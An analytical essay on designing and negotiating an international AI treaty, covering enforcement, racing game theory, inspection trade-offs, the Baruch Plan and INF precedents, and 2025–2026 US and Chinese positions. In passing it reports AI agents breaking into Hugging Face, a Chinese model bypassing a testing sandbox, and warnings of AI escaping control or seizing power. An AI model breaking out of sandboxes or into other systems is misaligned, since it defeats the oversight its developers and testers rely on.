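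Most treaties do worse. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so through norms and social pressure rather than slower legal processes.

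This is useful evidence against a treaty without penalties, but it is not enough to predict how an AI treaty would perform. Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, and states may accept strong enforcement only where they already intend to comply. That would make enforcement look more effective than it is. An average is also a poor guide to an unusual treaty, as the Montreal Protocol shows. Finally, gradual changes, such as lower tariffs, are easier to measure than the absence of a rare disaster.

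### Which weaknesses a designer can fix

A narrow mandate is the easiest weakness to avoid, but only while the treaty is being drafted. The IAEA had to ask states for wider access after Iraq exposed the gap in its mandate, and many states could refuse. An AI treaty should therefore cover undeclared sites and military projects from the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not require inspections in the United States and China, the two states that matter most.

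Funding is also a solvable problem. An annual fee of $10 for each of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would raise about $200 million, more than the IAEA spends on verification from its regular budget. The fee is a tiny fraction of a chip's price. If chipmakers paid it in advance when they registered each chip, no single government could leave the inspectorate short of money by withholding its contribution, as large members of UN bodies sometimes do.

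A body can depend less on its members by employing its own inspectors and owning its own cameras, though it will still need members' intelligence to find hidden sites. Members also have to impose the penalties, because no proposed AI body has an army or an economy.

The designers of an AI body can't abolish the Security Council veto, but they can keep most decisions away from it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore bring the sanctions back but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. The procedure settled the legal decision, but Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

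An AI treaty could apply the same idea to chips. Deliveries to a state would stop automatically if it refused an inspection, and would restart when inspectors got in or a large majority of members voted to resume them. This would work well against a state that imports its chips. Against the United States or China, the penalty would depend on whether the other country was willing to accept a confrontation, and a treaty clause can't guarantee that.

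### The right to leave

Most arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state itself judges whether they do. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

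A state that leaves in order to race is unlikely to hand over its chips first. The conditions would still be useful, because keeping the chips would be an open violation while it was still a member, and the other members would have a year to respond. North Korea's example suggests they might not respond in time.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. They could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Both options would make leaving the treaty much less attractive, but they would let a rival or a hacker disable a country's AI during an unrelated dispute. Countries could also put their most important data centres abroad, where the host could seize them if the owner left the treaty. This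 needs no new technology, but the owner would have to trust the host not to seize the chips for another reason.

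## Why rival powers refuse inspection

Two rivals can both prefer a treaty to a race and still refuse the inspections that would make the treaty credible. This problem is much older than AI and would exist whoever governed the United States and China.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose two equally strong states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control of its AI, which leaves each state worse off by an amount *C*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. The other numbers here are invented, and this game is simpler than the paper's.

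A state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both race, each wins half the time and can expect 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

| Choices | Payoff to state A if *C* = 1 | Payoff to state A if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A races, B restrains | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A restrains, B races | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and end up with 0.275 instead of 0.5.

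If losing control is five times as bad, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and in this example the game becomes one once *C* exceeds about 2.3. In a trust dilemma, inspection only has to reassure each state that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to lead to a penalty for cheating, because a state would still want to cheat even if it were sure its rival had stopped.

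Fear can also make a state hold back when its rival races. If each project carried its own 15% risk, two projects would bring the total to about 28%. With *C* = 5, the state would then expect −0.75 from holding back and about −1.03 from racing too. At the extreme, both governments expect what Aguirre calls AI winning the race, and neither expects to gain anything by finishing first.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing itself implies a trust dilemma, because it assumes superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed superpower. An AI that powerful would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The argument works well against a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance, but it has little force against one that only wants better AI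 than its rival and expects to control it. The second attitude is probably more common.

### When one state is ahead

When one state is ahead, agreement is harder because the two states want different treaties. Suppose the leader would win an open race 80% of the time and a treaty would freeze its lead, making mutual restraint worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If the leader kept to the treaty, the follower could win by racing in secret. It would be tempted to unless it put *C* above 4.3, while the leader would be content to stop at any *C* above 0.3.

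Now suppose the treaty let the follower catch up, so that each side got 0.5. The leader could expect 0.68 − 0.15*C* from an open race, so it would prefer the race to the treaty if it estimated *C* at less than 1.2. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own draft.

A state may reject a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more, which political scientists call the problem of relative gains. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a related tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms, an idea it credits to the economist Thomas Schelling.

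In a paper not yet peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are almost evenly matched. It weakens when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither state is sure that anyone can build a superintelligence. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public are increasingly worried. That conclusion seems premature, because *C* in their model is the cost as governments see it, and a government may be much less worried than its scientists.

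### Why inspection can make both sides less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why arms treaties are scarce. A state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain nothing from having signed, because its rival would see the new weapons at once and respond as it would have without a treaty. Both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as they complied.

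Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who looks for forbidden missiles at a base also learns how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the monitored state complies if:

**(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k***

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period.
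- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses once the other state finds out.
- *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment.
- *k* is the cost of trying.

With λ = 0.1, *S* = 1, *G* = 8 and *k* = 0.2, detection has to be at least 56% likely to deter cheating. If *G*, the worth of the weapon, is only 5, 22% is enough. A few hidden nuclear weapons would be worth far more under a limit of zero than under a limit of a hundred, so a limit of zero needs more monitoring.

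Inspection also has to stay below a maximum. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it knows than keep the deal. If detection has to reach 56% but the inspected state becomes too exposed at 40%, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

The model predicts an agreement without inspectors if satellites and spies can verify compliance on their own. If inspectors are needed, it predicts an agreement only if they would reveal little beyond compliance.

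The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the prediction that rivals can agree to limits without inspectors when they can easily see each other's weapons. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low and it did not want France to find out how little it could do to honour a promise of protection.

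Iraq is the clearest example of a failure to reach agreement. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States could not be sure of this without very intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Inspecting either would have exposed his security arrangements while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

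Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

The Iraqi evidence is strong because it includes what the leaders said in private. But few governments face a rival that is trying to overthrow them, so the trade-off is usually milder. The trade-off is also hard to measure in advance. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity largely from what officials said during negotiations, so their theory is better at explaining past failures than predicting future ones.

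The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement, which is a real problem for any treaty that relies on a government to impose penalties. But Coe and Vaynman have a good answer to the doubt about hostile states. They argue that even a hostile state has little to gain from cheating if it is certain to be caught.

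### What an AI inspector could learn

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight AI proposals, of which seven would use on-site inspectors and six would allow challenge inspections. Their comparison leaves out objections based on sovereignty, which would depend on what else an inspector could find in a data centre.

| What an inspector might learn | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Run the model without paying to train it |
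| Code and training methods | Catch up faster, or reach the same ability with less compute |
| Work for the armed forces or spies | See what they rely on AI for, and look for weaknesses |
| Layout, power supply and cooling | Plan sabotage or a missile strike |
| The number of working chips | Discover that the state is weaker than it claims |

Model weights are the most dangerous item to expose, because a rival with a stolen copy could erase a lead within hours. The location of a large data centre is much less sensitive, because it is seldom secret. The interior is more sensitive than the location, especially if the rival has threatened sabotage. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works against inspection, because a government that talks about bombing data centres gives its rival a strong reason to refuse inspectors.

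How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule they are enforcing. Verifying a halt exposes much less than verifying licensed training, which requires evidence about code and data. But a halt also makes a successful violation more valuable, so detection has to be more reliable. Inspectors would probably have to visit more sites, though they would see less at each one.

The same chips can serve a bank, a hospital and an air force. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while companies train their most powerful models for sale to the public and operators can disguise training as ordinary use.

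The United States and China would also have different things to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed society more, because a free press has already published much of what inspectors would find in an open one. By that reasoning, China has more to lose. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute and lead in frontier models, so they have more worth stealing.

### The Baruch Plan

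In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI.

The offer began with a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. Its technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspections alone could never provide enough security. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous work itself. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. (It later turned out that fuel can't be made safe in this way.)

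The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over information and plants in stages and give up its bombs only at the end. The report set no date for the country to stop making bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the committee and made several changes:

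- No state could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies, rather than the authority, would mine and refine the raw materials.

The original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

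Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm almost immediately, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

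Moscow's main objection to the American plan was also about the order of steps. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories could help the Americans plan an attack on them. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made a similar criticism, saying that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the Americans decided whether to play. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority.

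Baruch cared most about the Security Council veto, though Acheson and others pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Council's permission, even by going to war. The veto on inspections in the MIRI draft is more harmful because a state could use it to hide evidence that the other state needs.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence and military planners.

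Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin had committed to building his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

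The order of concessions is the part of this history most relevant to AI. The leading power wants to see what its rival has before giving anything up, while the rival fears revealing everything and getting nothing in return. An AI treaty that began with a survey of Chinese chips while American companies kept training would repeat Baruch's mistake. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this because its registration deadlines apply to everyone at the same time.

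Other parts of the comparison are weaker. In 1946, governments controlled nuclear technology, and it had little economic value yet, whereas private companies develop AI and much of the economy already uses it. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear activity is easier to verify, and everybody had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. These differences make AI harder to control. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

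They also suggest that a fair bargain might have been easier to find in 1946 if the two sides had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons. But Roussel and colleagues find that near-equality makes racing most tempting. Both claims could be true, since equal states can more easily write fair terms but also have more to gain from cheating on them.

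### Rivals that let inspectors in

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let inspectors into each other's missile sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which satellites could not count reliably because they travelled on mobile launchers.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, the Americans proposed permanent access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to check what came out. The sensor would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the design of a permitted one.

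Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought detection would be good enough. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile. The treaty shows that rivals can accept inspectors, but they may still abandon an agreement later.

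The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same problem through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. It can also ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

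Inspecting rooms at random can reveal a lot while exposing relatively little of a site. If a site has 200 rooms and ten contain forbidden work, inspectors who enter 40 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the work fits in one room, the chance falls to 20%. Managed access has worked in exercises, but it has not yet been tested against a determined cheat.

War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, notes that states have reached arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Her argument fits the INF talks, which succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

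Inspection under the 1987 INF Treaty was also easier to accept because inspectors had a narrow question to answer and both superpowers could do without the banned missiles. They still had thousands of other nuclear missiles. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have no comparable substitute if superintelligence were banned.

The AI equivalent of the INF sensor would be a privacy-preserving check on a training run. Protecting secrets would be harder than it was with missiles, because a spy could copy a model's weights but couldn't copy a missile by watching it leave a factory. Until such checks are ready, states would expose the fewest secrets by agreeing to rules that inspectors can verify without access to a model, such as keeping a declared group of chips switched off.

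## What the United States and China accept and refuse

The American and Chinese governments have both begun to supervise AI developers at home, but neither has offered an international body any power over them. The two governments give different reasons for this, and only some are consistent with their actions.

### The American refusal

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He preferred "the independence and sovereignty of nations" to "bureaucratic management", warned that too much regulation stifles innovation, and called worry about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

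He repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026)). The Hugging Face breach happened between those two speeches and did not change the US position.

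Kratsios and Trump objected to different things, which matters to anyone drafting a treaty. Kratsios objected to international bodies, which leaves room for an agreement between two governments. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans in September for a line to Beijing about AI incidents, although the summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump's statement in Shenzhen was broader. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle SI", which would rule out a cap on training even if Washington and Beijing ran it alone.

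"SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use the term wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In official American usage, a treaty like MIRI's that prohibits superintelligence now sounds like a ban on AI, so its text would have to define the word very carefully.

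The United States doesn't object to every kind of international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke in 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everybody could trust. The convention has never had inspectors, so this could have been an important offer. But he didn't explain how the system would work, and the offer does not appear to have produced one that other states can use. The system would also have used AI to check for biological weapons, which is much easier for Washington to accept than foreigners checking American AI.

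### Testing the American reasons

The White House has said openly that its main motive is to lead the world in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on government review of new models because he didn't want to get "in the way of that lead" over China, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

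Commercial interest is part of the same motive. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an American order on AI exports meant to get the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A global regulator with its own standards would compete with that programme. There is also a military motive. Kratsios told the Council that AI would help "war fighters" make better and faster decisions.

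Sovereignty explains less of the US position than Kratsios suggested. The Commerce Department's November 2026 chip rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including some in allied countries, and can cover chips already installed there. That month the United States also signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. So it accepts international control of AI hardware when it chooses the members and writes most of the rules, but refuses control by a body whose other members could outvote it.

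The administration does sometimes intervene in what companies do. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. This intervention was heavier than most of what Kratsios warned against.

The explanation that best fits this conduct is that the United States wants to protect its lead. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of a treaty, because a government that refuses one in order to stay ahead might reconsider if its lead shrank or came to look dangerous, while a government that objected on principle to any outside authority would have no such reason to.

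### Britain loses early access, then regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, tests many American models before release, which is the closest thing to foreign inspection of them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing a Politico report, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

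A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and gave as the reason that "they're American companies." But the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American testers may have finished with Astra first. If not, the policy was newer or looser than the official claimed.

In October the administration reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) treats the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work, and the change does show that American officials can be persuaded. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more cautious when asked whether the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

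His caution seems right. Britain is a close ally with the best-funded testing agency of its kind, yet an informal request was enough to interrupt its access. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would have to open its models to a technical body whose staff would include Chinese officials.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that creates no legal duties. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control:

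1. Technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training as well as in use. They should also keep the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

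The first layer addresses the July failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The third layer could train the auditors that a treaty would later need. But the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so two companies could pass very different tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, which is more useful to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on it.

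The document does not rule out turning its measures into law. Ten days after the signing, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If that becomes an enforceable duty, it would provide the national part of the international registry that the 463 scientists asked for.

The American government also reviews some models itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complains that the framework for these reviews is confidential and asks Trump to publish it. The complaint is about American democracy, but the secrecy also means the reviews can't reassure Beijing, because Chinese officials have no way to learn what the reviewers looked for.

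### Who disagrees in Washington

American policy on domestic oversight has changed direction quickly. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn toward caution in June 2026, when Trump issued an executive order on AI security and, four days later, a national security memorandum. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed the order less than two weeks after the abandoned signing ceremony for an earlier one.

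Industry had meanwhile got the government's time to review a model before release cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites an account that Trump delayed the order after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. If companies can remove 60 days from a voluntary domestic review, they would presumably fight much harder against a treaty that stopped their training runs.

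But the companies don't all want the same thing. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Two days later Trump said such calls were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). About two weeks later, Amodei signed the accord with Trump. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the ceremony but didn't sign, and its president, Brad Smith, has since told the BBC that Britain is the best country to lead global regulation of AI.

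The administration's sharpest recent internal dispute has been over chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a company with origins in Singapore that is suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood "both sides of it" (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)). The Commerce Department then issued a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written.

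Congress mostly favours tighter controls on chips. The House has passed a bill to control remote access to American hardware. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. A president who wanted to offer China chips in return for inspections would therefore face resistance in Congress. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

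### What China says it wants

China's official position sounds like the opposite of the American one. At the Security Council in 2025, just before Kratsios spoke, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for the UN to play "a central role" in governing AI, with standards based on broad consensus. He also said AI must stay under human control.

He also pointed to the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China had released in Shanghai that July. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that AI governance was fragmented and called for a global framework soon, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). Li offered to share Chinese know-how with poorer countries and warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few states and companies. China proposed a new international organisation alongside the plan.

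China risks little by supporting the UN. A framework that depends on broad consensus can't impose anything on a country that withholds its consent, and China has a veto in the Security Council. Ma did not propose inspections or a limit on training. His most pointed demands concerned American export policy, including an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers" and to building "high fences around a small yard", a common description of the chip controls.

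China's position may still be sincere, since many developing countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it, and China has a political interest in speaking for them. But because the United States rejects global governance outright, nobody has forced China to say how much oversight of its own laboratories it would accept. China can therefore appear more open than the United States without letting outsiders oversee those laboratories.

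China's domestic rules give a better idea of what it takes seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces official concern to September 2024, when a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The regulator's 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

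These documents contradict the common American claim that China doesn't care about losing control of AI. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but rank and describe them differently. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which quotes him, adds that Chinese policymakers usually treat AI as a risk that standards and state supervision can contain. If those policymakers are confident of this, they have less reason to want a halt than MIRI does.

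The difference in ranking could complicate negotiations. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). An American negotiator could agree that a model escaping its test environment is a safety incident, but could not easily agree that a model criticising the Communist Party is one.

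### Why China would not slow down

Chen's essay appeared the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, responded to Amodei by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

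Amodei had made this response easy to give. He said a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and wrote that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. To Beijing, that looks like a request to slow down while staying behind. In the racing game described earlier, the follower gained much less than the leader from such a treaty.

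The suspicion is therefore well founded with regard to Amodei's package, but less convincing against a limit that applied equally to everyone. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so under MIRI's cap they would give up far more planned training than Chinese companies would. China's reaction in September does not show whether it would accept an equal halt, because it was responding to a proposal that treated countries differently.

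China's openness also has limits. Its developers publish the weights of many models, which lets foreigners test them without asking permission. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox that Britain's AI Security Institute was using to test it. But published weights don't reveal which chips a developer used or what data it trained on, which inspectors would need to know to verify a training limit.

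Training data has become a source of distrust. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation (training a model on another model's answers). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". An audit of training transcripts could settle the matter, but any developer that had done what the Americans allege would have a strong reason to oppose it.

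### Graded responses or red lines

The most interesting Chinese proposal since the September summit comes from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). The institute has links to the Ministry of State Security, so his views probably don't offend the government, though they are not its policy. A Korean news report by 최, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, sets out his argument:

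1. AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous.
2. The two countries should therefore adjust their response as the risk changes, instead of fixing abstract red lines.
3. To do that, they need a common language. They would have to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.
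4. They don't need the same industrial policy, and they don't need to share core technology or model weights.
5. This minimum of cooperation should continue even if their competition gets worse.

The third step goes further than anything Ma or Guo has said in public, because it treats stopping a training run as something the two governments could discuss. It also avoids the complaint that a pause would lock in one country's disadvantage, since a risk that triggers a pause could appear in either country.

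Liu is right that a fixed limit goes out of date, as every compute threshold does when algorithms improve. The weakness of his plan is that somebody has to decide when the risk has risen. Either government can deny that anything has changed if they must decide together, and if each decides alone, they have only promised to use good judgement. A fixed limit is cruder, but an inspector can check compliance with it. Negotiators could combine the two ideas by agreeing in advance on measurable triggers, such as a test score or a containment failure, and on what each trigger would require.

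Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed. This resembles the dispute over the Baruch Plan, in that each country would prefer the other to go first. The United States would like to know where China's chips are, while China would like to know what American models can do.

Other Chinese analysts do want red lines, at least for military uses. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same thing by the term. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has endorsed the proposals.

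Jiang and Liu disagree less than they seem to. Liu's objection applies to limits on how capable a model may become, which are hard to set. It doesn't apply to a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which restricts how a state uses models and so doesn't go out of date when they improve. Presidents Biden and Xi had already endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

### How the chip rules affect trust

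On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Existing controls covered shipments of hardware, so Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The count includes linked data centres that share work, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

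Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals around 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure.

The cluster size American officials have arrived at is thus almost the same as the size inspectors would need to find to enforce a treaty limit of 10²⁵ FLOP with a year's warning.

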